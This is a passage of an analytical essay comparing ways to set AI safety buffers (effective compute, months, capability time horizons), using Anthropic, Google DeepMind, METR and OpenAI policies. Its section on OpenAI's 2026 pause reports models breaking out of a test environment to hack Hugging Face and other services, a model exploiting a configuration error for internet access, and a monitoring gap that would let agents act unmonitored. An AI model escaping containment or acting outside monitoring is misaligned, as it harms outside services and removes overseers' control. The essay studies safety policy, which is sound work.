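Shah and colleagues also offer a partial answer. The harms that concern them most require a model to carry out complex plans reliably, so a model that suddenly improves at one narrow skill will probably still be limited by other weaknesses. They would tolerate moderate, rare surprises confined to a narrow skill, and they call for wider margins when progress is less predictable. A developer can reduce the mismatch by measuring effective compute on material close to the danger, as Anthropic planned to do with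 coding and science. How well this works is a measurement problem, and a buffer in months has the same problem.

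## The case for measuring the buffer in months

A developer leaves a buffer so that its safeguards will be ready when a model needs them. Preparing them means hiring security staff, buying hardware, sometimes constructing buildings, and paying experts to attack the result. Unless AI takes over much of this work, it takes about as long whether effective compute is growing quickly or slowly. The head of security therefore can't tell from a multiple of compute when to start. If a safeguard takes nine months to build, the alert has to come at least nine months before the danger.

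### Twenty months for one set of safeguards

Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stronger set of protections against theft and misuse, gives some idea of how long safety measures take to put in place. Anthropic committed to these protections on 19 September 2023, when it had already started on the security measures and thought it might need the full set within a year or two. It activated them 20 months later, on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. At the historical pace of 35x a year, effective compute grows about 370-fold in 20 months, and a 6x buffer would have covered six of those months.

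Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* (2025) describes more than 100 security controls. Many were standard practice at other security-conscious organisations, such as requiring two people to authorise access to the weights. A less common one limited how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights. Model weights are large, so a thief would need a long time to copy them over a slow connection, and the unusual traffic might reveal the theft. To set such limits, staff had to learn how data normally flowed out of the company's systems. Anthropic still called the limits preliminary at launch.

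The protections against misuse rely on classifiers, separate language models that read users' requests and the main model's answers and block help with biological weapons. Anthropic trained the classifiers, had experts try to defeat them, and paid outside researchers to look for remaining weaknesses before launch. It also had to reduce the number of harmless requests the classifiers blocked. Much of this work has to happen in order, because nobody can attack a classifier before it exists or repair a weakness before someone finds it. Extra staff can shorten the steps but can't do them all at once.

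Recruitment doesn't seem to explain the last year of the wait. In May 2024, a year before Anthropic activated ASL-3, around 8 percent of its employees were already working on security or related tasks. That was within the 5 to 10 percent that Anthropic expected ASL-3 to require. The 8 percent figure is cited in the discussion of Zach Stein-Perlman's *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* (2024), a LessWrong post about the company's second policy.

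Twenty months probably overstates the lead time, though, since no alert was forcing Anthropic to hurry. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), a longer report on the same protections, Anthropic said it decided to apply them to its next top model only after releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. That model was far enough below the capability threshold for biological weapons, but it had improved somewhat on proxy tasks for weapons work. Anthropic activated the protections about three months after that decision.

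The improvement worked as an informal alert, and three months' notice was enough because Anthropic had already spent well over a year preparing. A developer starting from nothing would have needed much more. So a developer can shorten the buffer it needs by doing more of the work before the alert.

Anthropic also acted before it knew whether Opus 4 needed the protections. It could no longer rule out that the model needed them, and it found that judging a model takes longer as the model nears a threshold. A company that waited for a firm answer would spend part of its buffer on testing and have less time left to build the protections.

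### Putting the safeguard and the danger on one calendar

Some protections take longer to put in place than those ASL-3 requires. Defending weights against the best-resourced governments may require special facilities and hardware that a developer has to plan years ahead.

Anthropic (2026) sets dates for work of this kind in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals. One project explored what it would take to run the company's main research on networks cut off from the outside world. In May 2026, Anthropic moved the deadline for the first phase from that month to the end of September because it wanted the staff to work on strengthening its security more generally. It also doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years, when it thought powerful AI might arrive. By October it had a working prototype of the main workflows, but it had not focused on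 physical security to the same standard.

The general strengthening has a target date of 1 July 2027. In the same roadmap, Anthropic considers it plausible that its AI systems could fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027. That date is a possibility, not a forecast, and the company expects to have met most of its goals by then. But readers can compare the two dates and see that the strengthening might come several months too late. If Anthropic had given the distance to automated research as a multiple of compute, readers would have had to guess the pace of progress to make that comparison.

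### Six weeks after the alert

The strongest objection to the compute buffer comes from applying the same comparison to Anthropic's 2023 numbers. If a model falls just short of the alert threshold, as little as 1.5x of its 6x buffer may be left at the next test, which is about six weeks of progress at the historical pace.

Testing takes up some of the six weeks too. If a full round lasts a month, as Anthropic's later policies allowed, the developer learns that it needs new safeguards less than two weeks before the model reaches the capability threshold.

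This is the worst case, and a typical one is better. If a model is equally likely to cross the alert threshold at any time between two tests, it will on average be 2x past the threshold when the developer finds out. The remaining 3x lasts 3.7 months at the historical pace. That would have been just enough for the final stage of ASL-3 if the testers took less than a month.

To guarantee nine months in the worst case, a developer that tests at every 4x increase in compute would need a buffer of about 58x (4 × 35^0.75). Guaranteeing 20 months would take a buffer of about 1,500x. A threshold that low would trigger an alert roughly two years before the danger, when the tests might have little to detect.

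Stating the buffer in months makes the shortfall obvious, though it doesn't remove this difficulty, because a 20-month warning still has to come from an equally weak model. A buffer of "6x" can mean six weeks, but it sounds like a wide margin to a reader who doesn't know both the evaluation interval and the pace of progress. A developer that sees six weeks of warning beside nine months of work knows that it must start before any alert.

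The developer can also test sooner when a model is close to a threshold. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic could allow such a model less than the usual 4x of further training before the next test. With a 6x buffer, stopping to test at 2x would leave 3x even in the worst case. This works only if the previous test was precise enough to show that the model was close.

### What a pause would have to do

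Defenders of the compute buffer reply that six weeks is enough, because under the 2023 policy Anthropic would stop training until the safeguards were ready. That is true if Anthropic does stop, but safety then depends mostly on the pause rather than the buffer.

If the safeguards take nine months and the buffer lasts six weeks, the pause has to last about seven and a half months. Competitors who continue at 35x a year would increase their effective compute roughly ninefold in that time. The company, its investors and its customers would have to accept that gap.

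In 2023, Anthropic promised to manage its plans and finances so that it could afford a pause, and to keep supplying its partners with the models they already had. It would use the pause to put the missing security in place. These promises matter because a company that needs revenue from its next model may find reasons to doubt an alert.

The promise to pause also has to remain in place when the policy changes. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a personal post about Anthropic's rewrite of the policy, says that the company could always revise its commitments, and that earlier versions explicitly allowed it to drop important ones if other developers did not make similar promises. The post acknowledges that readers could easily have thought the commitments were more binding. Since the rewrite, Anthropic has promised to delay only in certain competitive situations, although it says it would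 strongly consider pausing in others. The 2023 reply is therefore a much weaker defence of a 6x buffer today.

A faster safeguard could avoid both a long pause and a long buffer. Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed interim measures that gave the same assurance as ASL-3 but were quicker or simpler to put in place. Anthropic could block some answers, switch to a less capable model for dangerous subjects, or store the weights on a single-purpose isolated network. If no interim measure was good enough, it would withdraw the model from use or, for a security problem, delete the weights.

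Interim measures weaken the lead-time argument. A company may be able to isolate one model's weights long before it can run all its research on isolated networks. The relevant lead time is how long it takes to put in place the first measure that makes the model safe enough, which may be far shorter than 20 months. Anthropic has not published how long its interim measures would take. But an isolated model would be hard to sell or use for research, so the company would still be under pressure to finish the full safeguards.

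### Why Anthropic timed post-training gains by the calendar

Even when Anthropic used a compute trigger, it also kept a calendar trigger to cover fine-tuning, better prompting and the software that lets a model work as an agent, because it had no metric for their effect. It was still researching how to combine these improvements with effective compute in one measure.

Anthropic planned to track effective compute during pre-training, which captures a better algorithm or a larger training run but misses later changes to the model.

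A model's pre-training compute doesn't change once it is finished, so a 4x rule never triggers a second test, even if users learn to get much more out of the model. Anthropic's preliminary checks covered existing models as well as new ones, and six months of accumulated improvements were enough to require a full assessment.

Anthropic also made some allowance for a thief who stole a model in the months after a test and then improved it, another case in which the danger grows after the developer has stopped training. The allowance covered only techniques that a moderately resourced group could use, and Anthropic admitted that the future effect of those techniques was very difficult to estimate.

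But the calendar is only a substitute for the missing measurement. A single new technique can produce larger gains in a week than Anthropic's informal estimate implies for six months, and a calendar rule could leave that technique untested for almost six months. Gains could also be slower than Anthropic assumed, as Stein-Perlman suggests in a footnote. Without knowing the true rate, a developer can follow a six-month rule but can't know whether six months is short enough.

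### Three months or six

Anthropic lengthened the interval from three months to six in October 2024, which started an argument about how long it should be. Anthropic thought the shorter schedule crowded out better testing, but the one incident it described, a round that finished three days late, is weak support for that view and doesn't show that a company needs three more months. The teams may have had other experiences that Anthropic did not publish.

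Stein-Perlman thought six months was fine for the time being, but expected to be uncomfortable with it once models were closer to being dangerous and progress was faster. At that point, he argued, a developer should test the final version of each model before deploying it, rather than rely on having tested some model within the past six months and found it outside the safety buffer.

He also recognized that testing before deployment delays the release, which gives the company a reason to rush the tests. His alternative could therefore recreate the problem that Anthropic wanted to solve, with a product launch as the deadline instead of a calendar date.

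As models approach a threshold, the tests take longer, as Anthropic found with Opus 4, which favours a longer interval between tests. But a missed change is also more dangerous, which favours a shorter one. Developers could run quick tests often and slow tests only when the quick results give a reason. Anthropic allowed for this in 2023, when it suggested starting with a simple multiple-choice test and moving to harder stages if the model did well. The approach fails once models pass most of the quick tests, because every round then has to include the slow ones.

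The wording of the six-month rule caused a separate dispute. Anthropic promised to check "routinely" whether a model needed a full assessment, without saying how often. Stein-Perlman wanted a plain promise of a full assessment at least every six months. An Anthropic employee who had worked on the revision replied that the policy already required this. Stein-Perlman answered that if the company checked after five and a half months and again two months later, the full assessment would not begin until seven and a half months after the last one. Anthropic allowed a month for testing, so the results could arrive after eight and a half months.

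Another participant in the LessWrong discussion defended the change. The old rule seemed to require staff to finish each round of tests within three months of finishing the last one, which is awkward when nobody knows how long a round will take. The new rule set a time to start each round instead, which is sensible for scheduling. But a safety buffer has to last until the results are in, so a developer using the rule should add the testing time to the interval.

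### What outsiders can check

Stein-Perlman objected mainly because vague wording made it harder to state what Anthropic had promised and to compare the company with others, though he did not expect it to test too rarely. A clear calendar rule makes such comparisons easy.

Checking a multiple of effective compute requires information that companies keep private. Outsiders sometimes estimate how much computation went into a model, but they would also need to know how efficient its training methods were and which baseline and test data the company used. Anthropic's 2026 policy treats a model's architecture, size and cost as confidential. Outside reviewers of its Risk Reports may see such details but may not publish them. A reviewer could therefore check a compute figure and tell the public whether it seemed right, but the public would have to trust the reviewer.

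When Anthropic reviewed its first year, it could say how many days late its tests were, but not how far its buffer had fallen short of 6x. But the public learned about the late tests only because Anthropic reported them. Outsiders can check the date of a public event, such as the release of a report, but not the date of tests inside a company.

Months are more useful for intervals and deadlines than for the buffer itself. If a company promises to publish every six months, outsiders can check whether it does. But a claim that a model is six months from danger is a forecast, and it depends on private test results as much as a claim of a 6x compute buffer does. Outsiders can check the forecast only later, if the company reveals when a model reached the capability threshold.

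Outsiders can only partly check whether a company meets its deadlines for safeguards. When Anthropic delayed the first phase of its isolated-network project, anyone could see that the target had moved by four and a half months. But when the company reported in October 2026 that it had "broadly achieved" the substantive parts of that phase, outsiders had no independent way to tell how much of that work, if any, was unfinished.

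## The case for combining units or measuring capability directly

A compute trigger misses improvements made to a model after training, and a calendar trigger can come too late if progress suddenly speeds up. A developer can use both triggers at once, or calculate its compute buffer from the months it needs. It can also test how close its models are to dangerous capabilities, or hold back training until the safeguards are ready.

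### Testing at whichever limit comes first

Anthropic's 2025 policy combined the units by requiring a full assessment after a 4x increase in effective compute or six months, whichever came first. At the historical pace of 35x a year, models reach the 4x limit in 4.7 months, so the six-month limit rarely matters for a company's newest models. It would come first only if effective compute grew by less than 16x a year (4x every six months). The six-month limit covers post-training gains and also guards against errors in measuring effective compute. If staff underrate a new algorithm and think a model is 2x ahead when it is 5x ahead, they would still have to test it at six months.

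The weakness of the rule is that the two gains multiply. If post-training gains run at 3x a year, as Anthropic informally estimates, a model can improve by about 6.9x without reaching either limit. A developer could fix this by adding up the share of each limit that a model has used and testing when the total reaches one. For example, a model would be due for testing after a 2x increase and three months, because 2x is half of a 4x limit (two doublings make 4x) and three months is half of six. Under the same estimate, this rule keeps the combined gain at or below 4x.

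The same approach can set the size of the buffer. A developer could promise 6x or nine months, whichever puts the alert threshold further from the danger. If progress is 35x a year, nine months equals about 14x, so the buffer would be nine months. At 9x a year, nine months is only about 5.2x, so the buffer would be 6x. This gives the people building safeguards at least nine months, and keeps the buffer large enough in a slow year that a modest training run couldn't cross it. But someone has to know the pace of progress to convert nine months into a multiple of compute.

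### Deriving the multiple from the lead time

That calculation is the conversion formula in reverse. If L is the lead time in years, a buffer that lasts exactly that long is

**B = G^L**

At 35x a year, a six-month lead time needs a buffer of 35^0.5, or about 5.9x. If the pace doubles, the annual multiple becomes 1,225x and the same six months needs 35x. Doubling the pace always squares the buffer, so the buffer for a nine-month lead time goes from about 14x to 207x.

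These figures assume that the developer gets the alert the moment a model crosses the alert threshold. To cover the worst case, the developer has to add the testing time to L and multiply the resulting buffer by the evaluation interval. With tests at every 4x and a month for each round, a six-month lead time requires a buffer of 4 × 35^(7/12), or about 32x. If the pace doubles, the same lead time requires about 250x.

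The formula also shows why a single buffer doesn't suit every safeguard. At the historical pace, a filter that takes three months to build needs a 2.4x buffer, while a secure facility that takes two years needs 1,225x. A developer could set a separate alert threshold for each, but the facility's threshold would be so low that the developer might as well start building now.

The weak point is G, which has to be the growth rate over the coming months. Last year's rate will be too low if progress is speeding up, which is when the buffer matters most.

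Google DeepMind deals with changes of pace less formally. Version 3.1 of its framework, from April 2026, still allows Google to test more often or adjust its alert thresholds when progress outpaces the buffer. More frequent tests reduce the risk of overshoot but do little for the people building safeguards, who need a lower alert threshold. The framework contains no lead time or growth rate from which to calculate that lower threshold. Google designs its alert thresholds to protect against overshoot by flagging models that might reach the capability threshold before the next full assessment.

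Google can also update an alert threshold after a model has reached it, if staff judge that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from dangerous. That makes sense when a test was too easy, but it also lets the company narrow its buffer just after a model has reached the threshold.

Any adjustment of this kind can come too late. Suppose a company has a 5.9x buffer, and the pace doubles when its best model is 10x short of the capability threshold. The company notices at once and widens the buffer to 35x. The model is already inside the new buffer, so work on the safeguards starts immediately, but at the new pace the remaining 10x lasts only 3.9 months, and the company needs six. Without the adjustment it would have had three months at most.

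### Measuring the distance in capability

Anthropic's 2025 policy also contained a margin defined by capability rather than by months or compute. One of the policy's capability thresholds was the ability to do the whole job of a junior researcher working remotely for the company. Anthropic placed a checkpoint well before that threshold, at the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. By the time a model reached the checkpoint, the company aimed to have met its stronger security standard, or be close to meeting it, and it would begin testing for the full threshold.

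METR has developed a continuous scale of this kind, called the time horizon, and describes it in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Staff estimate how long a human expert would need for each task in a large collection. They then run a model on the tasks and fit a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the expert's time. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. A model with a five-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take an expert five hours, however long the model takes.

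In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, or about 4.3 months, down from 165 days in the previous version. METR updated the scale again in November with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which published new results for publicly available models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review report, reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially and gives the doubling time on METR's original chart as four months.

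If horizons double every d months, a lead time of L months requires the alert threshold to be a factor of 2^(L/d) below the dangerous task length. At 131 days per doubling, six months is 1.4 doublings, or a factor of 2.6. A developer that thought models would become dangerous at a 40-hour horizon would therefore set its alert threshold at about 15 hours. If the pace doubled, the threshold would need to be just under six hours.

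So this scale also needs a forecast of the pace. Its advantage is that it combines every kind of improvement, because testers measure what the model can do with its current training and tools. Nobody has to add post-training gains to pre-training gains or choose a baseline algorithm.

A 2.6x margin meant to last six months can disappear much sooner. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) compares two of Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12 hours. That 2.4x increase would have used up nearly all of the margin.

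Equal multiples on the scale are not always equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 models on 228 tasks. Between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, longer tasks were hardly more difficult. Outside that range, difficulty rose steadily with each doubling of task length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The leading models are now well past the 30-minute mark, so a 2.6x margin should represent roughly the same step in difficulty from one year to the next, at least within the range the tasks cover.

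Measured time horizons are less certain than the rate at which they grow. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tried different assumptions about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is about five months of progress at the current pace. The error cancels out if the developer defines the danger by a score on the same tasks. If the developer defines it by real work instead, such as a week of a researcher's work, the error could use up most of a six-month margin.

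Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has units that always stand for the same amount of improvement. Lewis accepts that a higher score is decent evidence that one model is better than another, but not that it shows how much better. If Lewis is right, a margin of "2.6x" or "ten points" means less than it seems to. The criticism applies less to Anthropic's checkpoint, which depends mainly on models managing tasks of a few hours before they can replace a researcher, not on how far apart those two abilities are.

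A composite index, which merges many tests into one score, can also hide the ability that matters. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee breaks down the index kept by the research group Epoch AI. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On software engineering alone, Astra scored 164 and Fable 5.1 scored 167. An alert threshold of 165 on the overall index would have flagged Astra and passed Fable 5.1, even if the danger came from software skills. A developer needs a separate scale for each danger, and building several good ones takes much more work.

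### When the tests saturate

A test saturates when the best models pass almost all of it. It can then show that a model is good, but it can't distinguish a model just above the test's ceiling from one far above it.

METR's original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less, and its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the expanded collection as nearly saturated. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the collection had few very long tasks and that the human times for those were more often guesses.

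The estimate of 12 hours for Opus 4.6 therefore had a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. At a doubling every 131 days, the ends of that interval are almost 16 months of progress apart. A developer with an alert threshold of 15 hours and a danger level of 40 hours could not have told whether Opus 4.6 was below the alert threshold or above the danger level.

METR responded in November by adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. On the current trend, each doubling of task length keeps the scale useful for only about four more months.

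A different limit appeared in the open-ended tasks, where METR asked models to design new tests of AI and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are still stronger at coding, where a computer can check the answer, than at work that requires judgement. A horizon based on software tasks could therefore trigger an alarm about automated research too early. It is probably a better guide to hacking, where success is easier to check.

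The effect of saturation on safety depends on how the developer responds to a result it can't interpret. Anthropic's 2025 rule required stronger safeguards on doubt alone, so a saturated test would cause them to be applied sooner. A developer that waits for clear evidence of danger may not learn that it has overshot.

### Limiting training until the safeguards are ready

A developer can also avoid forecasting the lead time by holding a model back until the safeguards are ready. A footnote in Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed this by letting the Responsible Scaling Officer set a step smaller than 4x for a model just below a threshold. The smaller limit applied until the stronger safeguards were in place, however long that took.

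The footnote gave no size for the smaller step. A cautious official could base it on the uncertainty in the tests. If a model seems to be 3x short of the threshold and the estimate could be wrong by a factor of two, the real distance might be only 1.5x, so the official would allow no more further training than that. The limit was also optional, since the official "may" impose it.

Once a model was over the threshold, the policy required the company to pause training equally capable models. Another footnote allowed that training to resume as soon as the stronger security was in place, even if the protections against misuse by customers were unfinished. This is reasonable if the danger is theft before release and misuse after it, but it leaves out the danger that a model will do harm by itself while the company is still training or testing it.

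### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

That danger led to the clearest example of a training limit so far. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. OpenAI immediately stopped running its leading models on research computers in any job that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, on the latest models it intended to release. The pause lasted two weeks and included some of the training for Astra, an unreleased model.

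Astra was not involved in the July incident, but it soon raised a separate concern. On the night of 6 August, after new tests and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI announced its conclusion the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI could be the first leading AI developer to commit to slowing work on one of its own models because of cyber concerns.

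OpenAI explained the wider slowdown on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The two-week pause was over, but the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Smaller training runs and tests continued so staff could check the safeguards and gather evidence about how the models behaved. Many other jobs waited until staff could move them to more secure systems, and safety research moved first.

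The new safeguards included stronger isolation from the internet and automatic monitoring of training and tests in which capable models used tools. If staff received a top-priority alert and could not confirm within 30 minutes that it was false, they were expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring added roughly 20 percent to the cost of running the models it covered, and wrote that the security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

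The large run restarted on 28 August, after the new requirements were in place, while some smaller experiments stayed on hold. OpenAI did not say when the hold on the large run began, but it lasted at least ten days, and at least four weeks if it began in July with the rest of the response. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the Critical level, the first OpenAI model to do so, and judged its safeguards sufficient for release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) accompanied the release two days later. The large run was for future versions of Astra, so the release did not have to wait for its results.

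OpenAI needed no estimate of its lead time or of the growth in compute, because it held the run until the safeguards were ready. But the company had no buffer left when it acted. An incident prompted the first pause, and Astra may already have been at the threshold when tests flagged it. An earlier alert would have let staff do at least some of the security work before the dangerous models existed.

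The limit also depended on OpenAI's judgement that the safeguards were ready, and an incident soon cast doubt on that judgement. In September, one of its research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October.

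An outside check before a restart could make it harder to declare safeguards ready too soon. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system. One could have let agents take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but Reuters reports that the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

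Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI is also rewriting its Preparedness Framework. The company wants the new version to cover safeguards during training as well as at release. The 2025 version tied most testing to releases, which would do little to prevent an incident like the one in July.

### Rivals that keep training

The usual objection to a training limit is that competitors will keep training without one. Anthropic weakened its own promise to pause for this reason. In its framework, Google makes the related point that some safeguards protect society only if all relevant developers provide similar protection.

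When Google decides whether a model is safe enough to release, it can also consider whether other public models are equally capable and have few protections, since its own release would then add little risk. That may be true of each release on its own, but if every developer reasoned this way, one careless company could lower the standard for all of them.

The objection is weaker against OpenAI's pause. A model that breaks out of its developer's systems can do harm whether or not a competitor is ahead, and stopping the risky runs removes that source of harm. The pause also put OpenAI at little competitive disadvantage. At 35x a year, a rival's effective compute grows about 1.3x in four weeks, and Astra still came out ahead of Fable 5.1 on Epoch AI's overall index. That result is weak evidence about longer pauses, especially since the longest delay affected later versions of Astra. Over nine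 months, a rival's effective compute would grow 14x.

For misuse by customers, the objection is harder to answer, because a competitor can release the same ability with weaker protections. A delay then helps mainly if defenders use the time. OpenAI planned to give a small group of testers first access to Astra's advanced cybersecurity abilities, then widen access for defensive work. If defenders find and fix enough flaws before a rival releases a similar model, the delay helps even if the rival never pauses.

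Faster training could also make short pauses less useful. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a September 2026 commentary, argues that such pauses will not mean much if OpenAI can do most of the training for Astra's successor, which already existed, within a week. At that speed, a company could make up for a two-week pause almost immediately. A limit that lasts until the safeguards are ready would still work, but staff would have to decide what "ready" means for each new model, perhaps every week.

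## Whether effective compute can be measured

A developer can count the operations in a training run almost exactly. Effective compute is harder to measure because it is the compute an older method would have needed to match the new model, and developers don't normally train a model with the older method to find out. They estimate it from a curve instead. The estimate works best for comparing two similar models from one company. It is less reliable when the models differ more, and it can miss most of what a model gains after pre-training.

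### Reading compute off a curve

The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a baseline training method and use it to train several models with different amounts of compute.
2. Test those models and fit a curve that predicts performance from compute.
3. Give the new model the same test.
4. Find the point on the curve with the same performance. The compute at that point is the new model's effective compute.

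The developer can divide this figure by the one for the last fully tested model to get the growth since then, and compare that growth with a trigger such as 4x.

The baseline models have to be as good as their compute allows, or the curve will be wrong. Davidson and colleagues ran into this problem when using the same procedure to value post-training enhancements. They estimated that asking a model to reason step by step was worth more than 9x the training compute on many benchmarks. But the larger of the two models they compared, Google's PaLM-540B, had trained on too little data for its size. This made extra compute look less useful than it was, and the prompting technique more valuable. Data from another set of models gave them much lower estimates.

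### How small errors grow

Test loss is the most common measure of performance for this purpose. It shows how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Some loss will always remain, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The rest, called the reducible loss, falls as compute grows.

The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose the baseline's reducible loss falls in proportion to compute to the power −0.05. If a new model has lower loss than an old one, the growth in effective compute is

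**K = (old reducible loss / new reducible loss)^20**

The exponent is 20 because 1 divided by 0.05 is 20. The curve is so flat that halving the reducible loss takes about a million times as much compute. A 4x increase in compute lowers the reducible loss by 6.7 percent, and the full 6x buffer lowers it by only 8.6 percent.

A reading of the reducible loss that is 1 percent too low therefore raises the compute estimate by about 22 percent. A reading 2 percent too low raises it by a factor of 1.5, which is all that remains of a 6x buffer after a 4x interval. If the total loss is 2.00 and the reducible part is 0.30, a reading that is 0.01 too low is off by only 0.5 percent of the total but 3.3 percent of the reducible part, and it roughly doubles the compute estimate.

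Developers can measure loss on a large test set with very little random error, so the bigger worry is the curve relating loss to compute. The same 8.6 percent drop in loss would mean 9.4x as much compute if the true exponent were −0.04, but 4.5x if it were −0.06.

The curve also has to be extrapolated beyond the models used to fit it. The 35x figure is based on training computation growing 4.2x a year and pre-training algorithms becoming 2.8x as efficient each year. At those rates, a frontier model after two years would have about 138 times the effective compute of the baseline's largest model, but the largest training runs would use only about 18 times as much computation. No company could therefore check the extrapolation by training a model with the old method at 138 times the baseline's computation.

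A developer can avoid such long extrapolations by choosing a new baseline every year and multiplying the gains together. But a better method may help large models more than small ones, and Davidson and colleagues point out that the measured gain then depends on the direction of the comparison. Suppose the old method would need 5 × 10^25 operations to match a new model trained with 10^25, which is a gain of 5x. The new method might need 2.5 × 10^24 operations to match an old model trained with 10^25, which is a gain of 4x. Both figures are correct, but a trigger set at 4.5x would fire only on the first.

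### Anthropic's two definitions

In 2023 Anthropic defined effective compute as roughly the compute it would have taken to train a model without any improvements in pre-training or fine-tuning techniques. It gave loss on a test set as an example of how to track this. Test loss mostly doesn't reflect the fine-tuning improvements included in the definition, since fine-tuning can make a model far more useful without making it better at predicting general text.

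By 2025 Anthropic had narrowed the definition of effective compute to a pre-trained model's performance on relevant tasks, and planned to measure that performance on its weighted mix of datasets.

The change tied the measure more closely to the dangers, but it also made the result depend heavily on how the parts of the test are weighted. In the illustrative case above, suppose laboratory biology makes up 1 percent of the test, and a new model cuts the reducible loss on that part by 20 percent but is otherwise no better. Its overall reducible loss falls by 0.2 percent, so its effective compute rises by a factor of 1.04. If biology made up half of the test, the same model's effective compute would rise by a factor of 8.2.

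Neither number is the correct one. A measure weighted towards biology would flag this model but could miss one that had improved only at hacking. A developer could avoid the averaging by keeping a separate measure for each danger, but each would require its own baseline curve.

### When an ability rises faster than the loss suggests

Even a well-chosen test can be misleading if the dangerous ability depends on many small skills at once. If a task has 20 steps that all have to go right, a model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time completes the task 12 percent of the time. A small improvement to 95 percent per step triples the completion rate to 36 percent.

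Something similar may have happened in June 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model solved 64 percent of the problems in an internal agentic coding test, compared with 38 percent for Claude 3 Opus. Anthropic nevertheless found that the new model had not reached the 4x trigger for a full round of dangerous-capability tests.

The measurement may still have been right. Scores often rise quickly in the middle of their range, so an increase of less than 4x might be enough to go from 38 to 64 percent. The gain could also have come from post-training that the measure didn't capture. The safety problem is the same either way, because an ability close to one of Anthropic's own areas of concern had grown by two-thirds without setting off the trigger.

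Effective compute can also overstate how dangerous a model is. A model might be well past 4x in effective compute, as measured by test loss, and still lack the one skill an attacker needs. The developer would then run an unnecessary round of tests, which is much less serious than the opposite error.

### Compute-equivalent gains in 2023

Davidson and colleagues coined the term "compute-equivalent gain" for the multiple of training compute that a post-training enhancement is worth. The table gives some of their estimates, which come from experiments published up to 2023.

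| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning step by step | More than 9x on many benchmarks | None | 10x |
| Generating 100 answers and having a second model pick the best | More than 26x on a maths benchmark | About 0.05% | 200x |
| An agent that searches through possible actions | More than 10x on a coding benchmark | None | About 80x |
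| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned science papers | About 5x on science benchmarks, more than 67x on maths | About 10% | Unchanged |
| Training on human instructions and ratings | More than 3,900x at following instructions, none on many other language tests | About 0.3% | Unchanged |

The last two rows show how much the gain depends on the test. The fine-tuning on science papers produced Minerva, a Google model for mathematics and science. Assuming that scores rise steadily with each multiplication of compute, Davidson and colleagues estimated a gain of 5x on school-level word problems and 1,700x on competition problems. Having Minerva answer repeatedly and submit its most common answer raised the second figure to 1.2 million. They considered some of these estimates implausibly high.

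When more training compute barely improves the baseline on a particular test, almost any useful technique will look equal to an enormous training run. In the extreme case, the number is meaningless because no amount of training compute would have the same effect as the technique. For example, a bare language model cannot browse the web or execute code however much compute goes into its training, so it can never match an agent with those tools. Davidson and colleagues suggested comparing one agent design with another instead, but found little data for doing so.

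Developers also can't safely multiply the gains from several techniques. Davidson and colleagues suspected that techniques aimed at the same task would have diminishing returns when combined, but few studies had tested techniques both separately and together. They wanted researchers to run controlled experiments on one family of efficiently trained models, using benchmarks chosen in advance.

These estimates describe models of the GPT-3 and GPT-4 generations, and the 9x and 26x figures should not be applied to a 2026 model that has already learned to reason at length. The unevenness of the gains still matters, because a single multiple cannot describe a technique that greatly improves one ability and leaves others unchanged.

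### Reinforcement learning and time to think

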